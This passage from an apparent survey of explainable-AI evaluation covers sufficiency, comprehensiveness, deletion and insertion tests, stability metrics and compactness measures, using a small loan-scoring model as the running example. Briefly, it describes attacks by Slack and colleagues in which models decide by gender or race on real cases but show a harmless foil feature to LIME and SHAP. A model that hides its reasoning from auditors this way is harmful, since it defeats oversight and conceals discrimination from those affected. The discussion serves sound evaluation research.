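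In the small model, no attribution can reach an infidelity of zero over all seven deletions. The best possible attribution is roughly (0.26, 0.26, 0.21), with an infidelity of about 0.04. It gives c only 0.21, although deleting c lowers the score by exactly 0.3 whenever c is present. An attribution assigns one number to each feature and adds them up, so it cannot express "either document is enough". A single sentence could express the rule: having either proof of income, or both, adds 0.7, and a clean repayment record adds 0.3. Low infidelity may therefore be impossible for any attribution method, and a researcher who sees high infidelity would want to know the lowest value any attribution could have reached.

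A simpler test compares the sum of an attribution with the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey call this functional faithfulness. The formal rule behind it is called "completeness", which is yet another meaning of that word. P adds up to 1, the whole difference, but Q adds up to only 0.3. Shapley values always add up to the whole difference, so P would have passed whatever the model was. Sarpong and Commey note that methods built to obey the rule pass trivially. The attribution (0, 0, 1) would also pass, although it gives all the credit to c.

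### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A rationale selects features without giving them numbers, so a tester needs different measures for it. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two in 2020 for models that classify text. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when the model keeps only the rationale R:

SUFF(R) = v(N) − v(R)

*Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the model loses the rationale and keeps everything else:

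COMP(R) = v(N) − v(N without R)

A good rationale scores low on sufficiency, because it supports the output by itself, and high on comprehensiveness, because the output changes greatly without it. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the rationale is more sufficient. Testers also apply both measures to attributions by treating the few highest-ranked features as the rationale.

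| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.3 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| {a, b} | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0.3 |

Among the rationales with one feature, {a} is more sufficient but less comprehensive than {c}. One proof of income is enough to produce most of the score by itself, but removing it doesn't lower the score because the other proof is still there. The repayment record produces less of the score by itself, but no other feature can replace it when it is removed.

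Which of the two scores higher also depends on the length of the rationale. P's top feature is a or b and Q's is c, so at length one P scores higher on sufficiency and Q on comprehensiveness. At length two, P selects {a, b} and Q selects c and one of the proofs, so Q scores higher on sufficiency and P on comprehensiveness.

All of these reversals occur because a and b are redundant. If the model were 0.35·a + 0.35·b + 0.3·c, where neither proof can stand in for the other, P and Q would be the same attribution, with an infidelity of zero. The two rationale measures would also agree on which rationale is better, because in an additive model like this one, keeping a rationale adds exactly as much to the output as deleting it removes. If the bank required both documents, the opposite reversal would occur. With 0.7·min(a, b) in place of 0.7·max(a, b), deleting a alone lowers the output by 0.7,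 but keeping a alone adds nothing.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the problem is more general. They construct a model with four features and a single input, and find three attributions, one best on infidelity, one on sufficiency and one on comprehensiveness. The attribution with a perfect infidelity of zero ranks last on the other two criteria. Restoring a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict does not depend on erratic behaviour in the model.

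They trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in explanations. A rationale can mean that the output depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support the output. Both are claims about the model, and a rationale can be true on one reading and false on the other. On this view, {a} is correct for someone who wants to know which features would have been enough for approval, and incorrect for someone who wants to know which features' removal would have reversed it. This seems right, and it means that a tester has to decide what an explanation means before measuring whether it is true. How the tester can justify that decision depends on what the explanation is used for.

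### Agreement between a surrogate and its model

For surrogates, the usual test is the share of inputs on which the surrogate g and the model f make the same decision:

agreement = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

When the outputs are numbers, testers may use the average squared difference instead. Some researchers compare only the accuracy of the model with that of its surrogate, which can mislead. If each is right about 90% of applicants but they err on different people, they disagree about 20% of applicants.

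Agreement also depends on which inputs the tester uses. The surrogate 0.7·a + 0.3·c matched the small model perfectly on data where a and b were always equal. But if the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, the surrogate and the model agree on only six of the eight possible combinations of features, because applicants who supply b without a score below 0.5 on the surrogate but not on the model.

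Even testing on every possible input would not establish that an explanation is correct. Nauta and colleagues cite Anders and colleagues, who proved that for any classifier, someone can construct another that gives the same output on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps.

### Whether the tests separate the two properties

Incremental deletion can give evidence about either property, but Nauta and colleagues classify two related tests as measures of output-completeness only. The *preservation check* tests whether the decision stays the same when only the explanation is kept, and the *deletion check* tests whether the decision changes when the explanation is removed.

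These are essentially sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measured by a decision or an accuracy instead of a score. But Sarpong and Commey, Shanklin and colleagues, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* all count sufficiency and comprehensiveness as tests of faithfulness, which is another name for correctness. One paper may therefore report practically the same measurement as completeness that another reports as correctness.

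Suppose the input has a fourth feature, d, the applicant's favourite colour, which the small model ignores. The rationale {a, b, c, d} has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1, the best possible result on both, even though it wrongly includes d. A rationale consisting of the whole input always has a sufficiency of 0, because the model receives the same input as before. So the two measures are poor tests of "nothing but the truth", and Nauta and colleagues seem right to treat them as tests of completeness.

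In practice, researchers often compare rationales of equal length, which penalises a false feature indirectly because it takes the place of a true one. This penalty is unreliable when features are redundant. For example, {a, d} and {a, b} have the same sufficiency, 0.3, so this measure does not distinguish d, a favourite colour, from b, a second proof of income. Comprehensiveness does distinguish them, since it is 0 for {a, d} and 0.7 for {a, b}. But it cannot distinguish {a}, which is true but incomplete, from {d}, which is false, because deleting either one alone leaves the model's score at 1.

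Showing that a feature is irrelevant takes more work. The tester has to add it to every combination of the other features and confirm that the score never changes. For d there are eight combinations, but with 30 other features there would be more than a billion, so researchers delete features in a single order and accept that they will miss some interactions.

Dembinsky and colleagues merged the two properties partly because they are hard to measure separately. A single score may indeed not separate them, since low comprehensiveness can come from a false reason, a missing one, or both. Several tests together still can. If a rationale fails the deletion check, the tester can delete more features until the decision changes, which shows what the rationale left out. To look for false reasons, the tester can check whether each feature in the rationale affects the score in any of a sample of feature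 combinations. One such combination proves that the feature is relevant to the model, while finding none is weaker evidence that it is irrelevant, though this evidence gets stronger as the sample grows.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Even when no features are redundant, deletion tests have the same problem as baselines, because the output may fall only because the altered input is strange. A photograph with a grey square over the bird's head, or a sentence with a third of its words missing, is unlike anything in the model's training data. Picard and colleagues cite an argument that outputs on such inputs depend partly on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training.

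In the loan example, suppose again that a and b always agree in the bank's records. An application with only one of the two proofs is then already an unnatural input. The small model gives it a definite score because someone wrote down the formula. A neural network trained on the same records would have no reason to learn any particular answer for it. Deleting only a or only b tests the network on such applications, so the results for these redundant features could be largely accidental.

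Picard and colleagues found that the problem is worst for insertion. They measured how far the altered images lay from natural ones, as the network represents them. Highly unnatural images contributed 80% of the insertion score, whereas fairly natural ones contributed 80% of the deletion score. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of baseline values, so it favours whichever explanation method takes the fewest steps to produce an image that the network represents as close to natural. In tests with 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations, the ranking of methods was much more stable under insertion than under deletion. The rankings are stable because every baseline starts from a similarly unnatural image, so their stability doesn't show that insertion is the better test.

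They also checked what the network predicts for an image that contains only baseline values. The network should not favor any class, since there is nothing in the picture, but for most baselines it predicted one with high confidence.

Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that an explanation method could score well on deletion by selecting the pixels whose removal creates the most disruptive artefacts, whether or not the model had relied on them. A simple precaution is to also delete the same number of features at random and count only the difference between the two effects. Nauta and colleagues recommend this for small changes in accuracy, which may come from distortion alone. The control is imperfect because random deletions scatter small holes across an image, while deletions guided by a heatmap usually remove one connected region, and the two kinds of damage may not be equally disruptive.

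The best-known reply is to retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues' procedure, ROAR, deletes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from every training example, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model is trained on inputs with deleted features, such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. The procedure requires a lot of computation. Comparing 15 methods at five levels of deletion would take 75 training runs, and more if the tester repeats each one to average out chance.

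Retraining also makes the test less valid, because the tester is no longer examining the original model. Suppose a bank's model is 0.7·a + 0.3·c and does not use b, which carries the same information as a. Deleting a lowers the model's score from 1 to 0.3, so a is its most important feature. But a model retrained without a will learn to use b and lose no accuracy, which makes a look worthless. Retraining measures whether a feature provides information that the rest of the data cannot, which is useful to know about a dataset, but an explanation is supposed to be correct about a particular model.

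Other researchers keep the original model and look for better replacement values. Nauta and colleagues describe using a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to fill in the deleted region. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that the filled-in inputs can also be unnatural. Even a plain mask can reveal information through its shape, since a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. The ROAD method addresses this problem by estimating the missing values from the rest of the input, which also makes retraining unnecessary.

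A very good replacement has the opposite fault of restoring what was deleted. If a tester deletes feature a from an application that still contains b, a well-trained generator will put a back, because the two always occur together. The completed application is natural, but nothing has been deleted. Isolating the effect of a requires an input with b but without a, and no such input occurs in the data. So no replacement value can both keep the input natural and cleanly delete one redundant feature. A natural replacement can at most treat a and b as a group, and reporting them that way is often sensible.

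Picard and colleagues propose a compromise. They take replacement pixels from an image optimised so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero. The network therefore detects no features in this image, although the image is less unnatural to the network than a plain grey one. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping inputs natural but did not eliminate it. Each network also needs its own baseline image, which makes scores harder to compare across networks.

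For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the milder alternative of altering a word's numerical representation without removing the word entirely. The thesis still presents sufficiency and comprehensiveness as tests of particular kinds of dependence, which researchers should report alongside other properties.

Natural-looking inputs would not be enough to show that an explanation is correct if the model reached the same output by a different route. Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested this possibility in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* by building heatmaps to maximise the insertion score. These heatmaps scored higher than those from any other method in the comparison, but they were fragmented and noisy. The same procedure could get a network to predict the target class from an entirely black image.

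To find out whether the network was still using its original evidence, Zhang and McMillan looked inside it. For each photograph they switched off internal channels, which are the network's learned feature detectors, one at a time. At each step they chose the channel whose loss hurt the original prediction most, and they stopped when the predicted probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off and calculated

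ρ = (insertion score without the channels) / (normal insertion score)

If a heatmap picks out the evidence behind the original prediction, ρ should be low. For the optimised heatmaps, it was about 0.79 to 0.82, so around four fifths of the score remained without the channels that had supported the original prediction. Ordinary explanation methods don't optimise the insertion curve directly, so they may exploit this weakness less. But an explanation can get a top insertion score and still misrepresent how the network reached its decision.

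Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking any optimisation step that would push the network's internal activity further from its activity on the original photograph. Their check requires access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. It also raises the problem of baselines again, because switching off a channel means choosing a value to replace it. They chose zero because using each channel's average could introduce signals resembling real features and produce ratios above one.

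## Consistency and continuity: when explanations should stay the same

Tests of consistency and continuity compare explanations with one another, whereas tests of correctness compare an explanation with the model. Testing consistency or continuity therefore doesn't require a known correct explanation, but the tester has to decide which explanations should match. Researchers use words such as "stability" and "robustness" for at least four different requirements.

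| Demand | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | the input and the model | the random numbers that the explanation method draws |
| Implementation invariance | the input, and the model's output for every possible input | how the model computes its output |
| Agreement after retraining | the input, the training data and the type of model | the random seed used in training |
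| Similar explanations for similar inputs | the model | the input, slightly |

Consistency means that repeating an explanation method on the same model and input gives the same explanation, and continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Researchers disagree about whether explanations should also match between models that give the same output for every input, which is called implementation invariance, and whether they should match after a model is retrained. Co-12 includes implementation invariance in consistency, but VXAI does not. Some researchers also treat these two requirements as one. Tseng and colleagues, for example, tested "implementation invariance" by comparing models trained from different random starting points, although such models rarely give the same output for every input.

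### Repeated runs

Estimated Shapley values can differ between runs because a model with many features has too many orders of arrival to try them all, so the software samples some. In the small lending model, 0.7·max(a, b) + 0.3·c, whichever proof of income arrives first gets 0.7 and the other gets nothing. If the software samples n orders, its estimate for a has a standard deviation of 0.35/√n around the true value of 0.35. With 10 orders, the standard deviation is 0.11, and about three runs in four will rank one document above the other even though their true values are equal. With 10,000 orders, the standard deviation is 0.0035.

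Dembinsky and colleagues found that some testers measure the share of runs that give identical explanations, while others measure how much each feature's weight varies between runs. Variation is the better measure here because, even with 10,000 orders, fewer than 1% of pairs of runs would match exactly, although the differences would be too small to matter.

If the random numbers are fixed, an unlucky result with 10 orders will recur every time. Adding samples until the explanation stabilizes is safer, and Graziani and colleagues choose a method's settings in roughly this way.

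Dembinsky and colleagues also count insensitivity to a method's settings as consistency. That standard is reasonable for a setting that controls precision, such as the number of samples, but not for one that changes what the method measures, such as the baseline value.

### Measuring continuity

The usual argument for continuity is that people apply an explanation to cases that look the same to them, and may make a bad decision if it doesn't carry over. Subhash and colleagues add the danger of manipulation, citing a warning by Ghorbani and colleagues that someone could imperceptibly alter a medical image so that the diagnosis stays the same but the heatmap no longer highlights the tumour.

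Let E(x) be the explanation of input x, let ‖ ‖ be a measure of distance, and let x′ be any input within a distance r of x. The *local Lipschitz estimate*, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max over x′ of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

*Maximum sensitivity* leaves out the division. It comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, the paper that also introduced infidelity:

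SENS(x) = max over x′ of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖

Lower is better for both, and SENS cannot exceed r times L. Since a few isolated points can determine a maximum, Bhatt and colleagues proposed averaging the change over the neighbourhood instead.

The small model shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a and b can now take any value, such as how strongly each document supports the stated income, and the explanation is the gradient, which gives each feature the rate at which the score changes when only that feature changes very slightly. At (1.01, 1.00, 1), a is larger than b, so the gradient is (0.7, 0, 0.3). At (1.00, 1.01, 1), b is larger, so the gradient is (0, 0.7, 0.3). Between these two points, the input moves by 0.014 and the explanation moves by 0.99, 70 times as far.

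That ratio is for one pair of inputs. The next table gives the scores for the whole neighbourhood of (1.01, 1.00, 1), using straight-line distance.

| Radius r | Local Lipschitz estimate | Maximum sensitivity | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 140 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 140 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

At the smallest radius, a is larger than b throughout the neighbourhood, so the explanation is perfectly continuous. At 0.01, b is larger than a in about 6% of the neighbourhood, which gives the worst possible worst-case score but still a good average. In practice, testers estimate these scores from a sample of neighbours. A tester who drew only ten at this radius would miss the jump more than half the time and report a perfect score.

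The Lipschitz estimate also depends heavily on how close the input is to the line. As the input approaches the line, a smaller step is enough to cross it, so the estimate grows without limit while maximum sensitivity stays at 0.99.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. The two gradients are exact opposites by rank correlation (−1), but they share one of their top two features ({a, c} and {b, c}). Measuring income in thousands of euros instead of euros also changes which applicants count as neighbours.

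### When a true explanation has to jump

Both gradients describe the model correctly. At (1.01, 1.00, 1), a slightly stronger document b would not raise the score, and at (1.00, 1.01, 1), a slightly stronger document a would not. Giving both applicants the same explanation would improve the continuity score, but it would mislead at least one of them about which document to strengthen.

Shapley values barely change between the same two points. With a baseline of zero, they go from (0.357, 0.350, 0.3) to (0.350, 0.357, 0.3). This change is 0.7 times the change in the input, a hundredth of the gradient's ratio. Shapley values are this stable because they measure the effect of missing documents, which is nearly the same for both applicants. That doesn't make them a better explanation than the gradient. A continuity score is therefore little help in choosing between two methods unless both measure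 the same thing.

In the extreme case, the explanation is constant, as when a bank tells every applicant that income, debts and missed payments each count for a third of the decision. This explanation's local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity would both be zero, the best possible score, and it would also be repeatable, implementation invariant and unaffected by retraining. Yeh and colleagues call a constant explanation "vacuous" and point out that it is the best by every variant of their sensitivity measure. They recommend lowering sensitivity only as far as fidelity allows.

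*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a narrower definition of stability, under which an explanation should change little when only the "unimportant features" of an input vary. This doesn't help in the small model. At (1.01, 1.00, 1), the gradient gives b zero importance, yet raising b by 0.02 makes it the document that counts. The definition is also somewhat circular if the tester uses the explanation to decide which features are unimportant.

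It is better to judge an explanation's continuity relative to how much the model itself changes. Subhash and colleagues distinguish the sensitivity of an explanation from the sensitivity of the model, and note that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing model may also have to change fast. An explanation is at fault if it changes more than the model does, or if it stays the same when the model changes.

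### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, build this idea into a metric called *relative stability*:

max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(D, ε)

The numerator is the percentage change in the explanation, feature by feature, which allows comparison between methods whose numbers differ in size. D is the change that might justify it, and there are three versions:

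- the percentage change in the input
- the percentage change in the network's internal activations
- the change in the model's raw output scores, before it picks a class

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the calculation includes only neighbours with the same predicted class. Despite the name, a high score means the explanation is unstable.

Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on credit, bail and income data, using 100 test cases from each dataset and 50 altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did best on the versions of the metric that use activations and outputs, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average. This result is hard to interpret, because averaging over neighbours reduces the metric's numerator, the change in the explanation, whether or not the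 explanation follows the model more closely.

The metric also works poorly for the two applicants in the small model. The percentage change is undefined because the first gradient contains a zero. Even if the tester fixes this, the output version gives a pair of true explanations a very bad score. The model's score is 1.007 at both points, so D is zero and the formula divides by ε.

The version that uses activations does better. Suppose the network computes max(a, b) as b + max(0, a − b). The unit max(0, a − b) falls from 0.01 to 0, and this 100% change reflects the switch from one document to the other. But if the network instead computes max(a, b) as a + max(0, b − a), the unit max(0, b − a) starts at zero, so the percentage change is undefined again. This version also requires access to the network's internals, so Agarwal and colleagues offer the output version for closed models.

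A deeper limitation is that relative stability only penalises explanations for changing too much. The constant explanation still gets a perfect score on all three versions because its numerator is zero. Subhash and colleagues describe a two-sided condition by Dai and colleagues, who ask that when only a protected attribute such as gender changes, the explanation should change by about as much as the output. A constant explanation fails this condition whenever the output changes. However, the condition still depends on outputs, so it misses changes in reasoning that leave the output the same.

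### Whether two implementations should share an explanation

The case for implementation invariance is that people encounter only a model's behaviour. If two programs give every possible applicant the same score, no applicant could gain or lose by dealing with one instead of the other, so a difference between the programs' explanations would be of no use to applicants.

The gradient at the original input, (1, 1, 1), is an example of a useless difference. The function has no single slope there because a and b are tied. Software usually treats the slopes of max(0, x) and |x| at zero as 0, so the gradient depends on how the programmer wrote the formula.

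| How the program computes max(a, b) | Gradient of the score at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| b + max(0, a − b) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| a + max(0, b − a) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) |
| (a + b + \|a − b\|) / 2 | (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) |

An applicant who received one of these would be learning about a software convention.

Some explanations are meant to describe how a model works inside, so two models that always give the same output may need different explanations. Suppose two programs always give applicants the same scores, but one opens the payslip and looks at the bank statement only if the payslip is missing, while the other does the reverse. An auditor who wants to know which private documents the bank reads needs a different explanation for each program, and a method that gave the same one for both would be wrong about one of them. This is why Dembinsky and colleagues leave the demand for identical explanations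 in such cases out of consistency.

Each argument seems right about a different kind of explanation. Explanations of a model's behaviour should be implementation invariant, while explanations of its internal reasoning should not. Methods that use only inputs and outputs are automatically implementation invariant, apart from random variation, so having this property is no evidence that they are good.

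A fair test of methods that use a model's internals makes a change that doesn't affect the model's reasoning. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one such test by Kindermans and colleagues, who shift all the inputs by a constant and adjust the network's first layer to cancel the shift. Suppose the bank starts recording a clean repayment record as 2 instead of 1, and a bad one as 1 instead of 0, and corrects the model accordingly. The model's reasoning hasn't changed, but the popular attribution "gradient times input" now gives c a value of 0.6 instead of 0.3, which neither side of the argument would defend.

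Dembinsky and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. Under continuity, they include tests in which an attacker slightly alters a model's weights, leaving its predictions almost unchanged, and a good explanation is expected to hardly change either. The purpose is sensible, since such attacks can hide a model's bias. But the test is fair only if the new weights did not change the model's reasoning, which the tester would have to check separately.

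### Models that agree for different reasons

Retraining raises the same problem in a more common form. If a and b are always equal in the bank's records, one training run may produce 0.7·a + 0.3·c and the next 0.7·b + 0.3·c. The two models agree on every past applicant, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers call a group of models that predict about equally well a *Rashomon set*. Atanasova and colleagues ask that explanations match across random seeds only when the models follow the same reasoning. This is the right condition, but testing it requires already knowing the reasoning.

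Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, go further and argue that explanations are valuable precisely because they can differ within such a set. A bank with several equally accurate models could use explanations to find the one that ignores gender. They propose three principles for metrics:

- *Local contextualization*: the metric should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
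- *Model relativism*: the metric should favour a different explanation when a different model reaches its predictions by another mechanism.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

Rawal and colleagues mainly criticize six metrics that compare an explanation with a supposedly correct one. For a linear model, testers often use the coefficients as the correct explanation. The metrics depend only on which features the explanation selects, their order or their signs. For the model 0.7·X₁ + 0.3·X₂, any explanation that gives X₁ a larger positive number than X₂ therefore gets a perfect score. The same explanations get perfect scores for a model with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, even though X₁ counts for 1.7 times as much as X₂ in that model and 2.3 times as much in the first. Rawal and colleagues conclude that these metrics hide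 differences between models.

The example shows that the metrics are too coarse, but a tester could fix this by comparing the numbers themselves. Rawal and colleagues also object that the correct explanation stays the same for every input. This objection seems weak for a linear model, because its coefficients are the same for every input.

Their own metric, AXE, takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the real cases most similar to the input on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for those cases. The score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly. AXE never creates artificial inputs, so it avoids the problem with deletion tests.

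To test it, Rawal and colleagues used an attack by Slack and colleagues. The attacked models decide real cases by a protected attribute (gender or race) alone, but switch to a harmless "foil" feature on artificial inputs like those that LIME and SHAP (a widely used way of estimating Shapley values) generate. As a result, the explanations attribute the decisions to the foil. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets, one on credit and two on criminal justice, and checked whether each metric gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected attribute than to those that named a foil.

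AXE got all ten right. A metric that perturbs the features marked as important in an explanation failed on three, and one that perturbs the features marked as unimportant failed on seven. For one of the credit models, the first perturbation metric scored the true explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148, where higher is better. AXE scored them 1.00 and 0.68.

This is good evidence for the on-manifold principle and another reason to distrust tests on artificial inputs. The experiment did not include continuity metrics, so it is not evidence against them. The foils were fairly easy to rule out because they predicted the models' outputs only 68% to 77% of the time. A foil that closely tracked gender would have scored almost as well as gender itself.

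AXE is also weak on model relativism. It uses only the set of top features from an explanation, so it cannot distinguish an attribution of (0.7, 0.3) from one of (0.5, 0.3) either. It also has access only to the data and the model's predictions. If a and b always agree, it therefore gives any explanation the same score whether the model is 0.7·a + 0.3·c or 0.7·b + 0.3·c. A tester could separate these two models by submitting an application with a but not b, but the on-manifold principle excludes such unnatural inputs. The only remaining way to tell which document a model relies on is to inspect its internals.

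## Compactness and coherence: size, and agreement with what people expect

An explanation can be true of a model and the same on every run but still be useless to its reader. If a bank's model uses 400 features, few applicants will read to the end of a list of 400 numbers. Compactness (how small an explanation is) and coherence (how well it agrees with people's expectations) both depend on the reader. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no readers, so its metrics are based on substitutes, such as a count of features for compactness or outlines that experts drew on images in advance for coherence.

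### Feature counts, entropy and sparseness

The simplest measure of compactness is the number of non-zero entries in an attribution. In the small lending model, Q = (0, 0, 0.30) has one and P = (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) has three. Attributions for neural networks rarely contain exact zeros, so testers usually count the entries above some threshold. The result can depend on the threshold, and Dembinsky and colleagues describe a version that combines counts from many thresholds.

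Other metrics need no threshold because they measure how concentrated the attribution is. Bhatt and colleagues first turn each feature's number into a share of the total:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

They then calculate the entropy of the shares, where a share of zero adds nothing:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the importance, and it reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d features have equal shares. Q has an entropy of 0. P has an entropy of about 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), almost exactly the maximum for three features. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. For P, this is 2.99.

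*Sparseness* is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, applied to the same numbers. It is 0 when all features have equal shares and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has everything. Q scores 0.67, the highest possible value with three features, and P scores 0.03. Higher scores are better, unlike with entropy.

Q is more compact by all of these metrics, but they are calculated without using the model. An attribution that gave all the credit to the applicant's favourite colour would score as well as Q. Converting the numbers to shares also discards their total, so the entropy of Q is 0 even though Q accounts for only 0.3 of a score of 1.

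### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Martínez tie an explanation's size to the model's behaviour. Their *effective complexity*, as Subhash and colleagues present it, is the smallest number of top-ranked features a tester can keep, randomising the rest, while the expected error in the model's output stays below a set tolerance. In the small model, a tester can delete the other features instead of randomising them and use the drop in the score as the error.

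| Top features kept | Drop in score, P's order | Drop in score, Q's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, P needs three features and Q needs two. With a tolerance of 0.4, P needs only one and Q still needs two, so the ranking reverses. Q needs a second feature because its one non-zero entry, the repayment record, produces a score of only 0.3 by itself, so the tester has to add a document that has a value of zero in Q.

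Effective complexity is therefore partly a measure of output-completeness, which makes it harder to cheat than a plain count. But *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for the number of entries above a threshold, regardless of the model's output. By that definition, Q scores 1 and P scores 3 at any low threshold.

### Rules, counterfactuals and redundancy

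Testers count the rules or the conditions per rule in a rule-based surrogate, and the leaves or levels in a decision tree. Which count to use depends on how much of the surrogate a person has to read. An auditor would have to check all 63 questions in a balanced tree with 64 leaves, but each applicant's decision depends on only six of them.

Rule sets can also contain redundant rules. Suppose one rule refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and another refuses anyone who meets that condition and has also missed a payment. The first rule already covers everyone the second covers. One *redundancy* metric measures how many inputs fall under more than one rule, and another measures how many conditions the rules share.

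Redundancy in an explanation is different from redundancy in the model. P lists two documents that can replace each other. Dropping one would shorten P but hide that the applicant has a spare.

A counterfactual can be small because it changes few features or because its total change is small. Dembinsky and colleagues call these properties sparsity and proximity. If an applicant is told to cut their debts by 4,000, only one feature changes, whereas cutting debts by 1,000 and earning 1,000 more changes two features but by a smaller total. A tester has to decide which counts as smaller.

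### Small size or little effort

Developers want compact explanations because people can take in only a limited amount of information. Subhash and colleagues cite user studies in which the mental effort of reading an explanation significantly affected its usefulness. If that effort is what matters, size is a rough guide to it. Subhash and colleagues also warn that entropy may not match people's idea of complexity.

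Q is a good example of the gap. It is a single number, but an applicant who learned that only the repayment record counted would wonder why the bank had asked for proof of income. A one-sentence statement of the model's rule is longer than Q but probably takes less effort to understand. Narayanan and colleagues try to measure effort more closely by counting "cognitive chunks", the distinct concepts an explanation uses. If a bank defines "high debt" once and uses the term in five rules, it adds only one chunk.

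Effort also depends on whether the units of an explanation mean anything to the reader, which Co-12 treats separately as *covariate complexity*. For text, this is a reason to explain a decision in terms of words, even if the model represents them as long lists of numbers.

Better units can improve several scores at once. If the bank treats the two documents as one feature called "proof of income", the attribution becomes 0.7 for proof of income and 0.3 for the repayment record. Its entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.61, and its infidelity falls to zero, provided testers delete the two documents together. But applicants can no longer tell that one document would have been enough.

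Merging too many features can make an explanation useless in a way that no measure of size would detect. Someone could combine all three features into a single "credit index", defined as 0.7·max(a, b) + 0.3·c, and report that the index accounts for the whole score. This explanation is true and has an entropy of 0, but the applicant learns nothing from it because the index is just the score under another name.

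The main automated test of units is *covariate homogeneity*, which compares each unit with a list of concepts that people have labelled. If an explanation of a bird classifier uses a group of 50 image patches and 45 of them show beaks, the group is 90% pure. Nauta and colleagues describe similar tests for models whose internal dimensions should each represent one concept, such as a smile. These tests cover only the listed concepts, so a unit that people would easily recognise may score badly because nobody labelled its concept.

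Papers differ on which property the entropy of an attribution belongs to. Nauta and colleagues list it under covariate complexity, as a measure of how noisy the attribution is, while Subhash and colleagues list it under compactness.

### Tidy heatmaps that count as complex

These metrics have a more serious fault when applied to images. Klein and colleagues, who compared 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics, noticed that their three measures of complexity (entropy, sparseness and the count above a threshold) hardly ever gave conflicting results. The measures also tended to rate methods that highlight connected regions as more complex than their heatmaps looked.

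One such method is Grad-CAM, which finds the internal feature maps that most affect the network's score for a class, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image. On images, its average rank for low complexity was 12th of 17, and its variant Grad-CAM++ ranked 14th. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network to individual pixels and tends to select very few of them, ranked first.

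The reason is that all three metrics ignore where the pixels are. Suppose one heatmap marks a solid square of 10 by 10 pixels, and another marks 60 isolated pixels scattered over the image, with equal weight on every marked pixel. The square has an entropy of ln 100 = 4.61 and the scattered pixels ln 60 = 4.09, so entropy rates the scattered pixels as more compact. Sparseness and the count do too. Randomly shuffling any heatmap's pixels would leave all three scores unchanged.

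Image resolution causes a related problem. If each pixel becomes four smaller ones of the same colour, the picture looks the same but its entropy rises by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Mathematically, the metrics do not depend on location. Klein and colleagues claim that this makes them poor measures of complexity for people, but they base this claim on their own impression of the heatmaps and did not test it on participants. Their rankings don't fit the pattern perfectly either. Expected Gradients, which also scores pixels individually, came last on all three metrics, and one of the region-based methods came eighth. Still, most people are unlikely to find 60 scattered dots simpler than one square. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new metrics or returning to user studies.

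Dembinsky and colleagues describe two existing metrics that do take location into account, under the heading of *cohesion*. Lower scores are better on both metrics. Fong and Vedaldi measure the area of the smallest rectangle that contains every highlighted pixel, which is 100 pixels for the square and could be almost the whole image for the dots. Saifullah and colleagues add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If highlighted pixels have the value 1 and the rest 0, the square scores 40, for the 40 pixel edges around its border, and the dots score 240, for four edges each.

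These metrics can also give misleading scores. The rectangle metric penalises a correct heatmap that marks two objects in opposite corners, and the smoothness metric gives a blank heatmap a perfect score.

### How testers measure coherence

Coherence metrics compare an explanation with an answer people consider reasonable. For images, the answer is usually an outline or box someone has drawn around the relevant object, and the scores measure *localization*, or how well the heatmap falls inside it.

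- The *pointing game* is the share of images in which the hottest pixel lies inside the outline.
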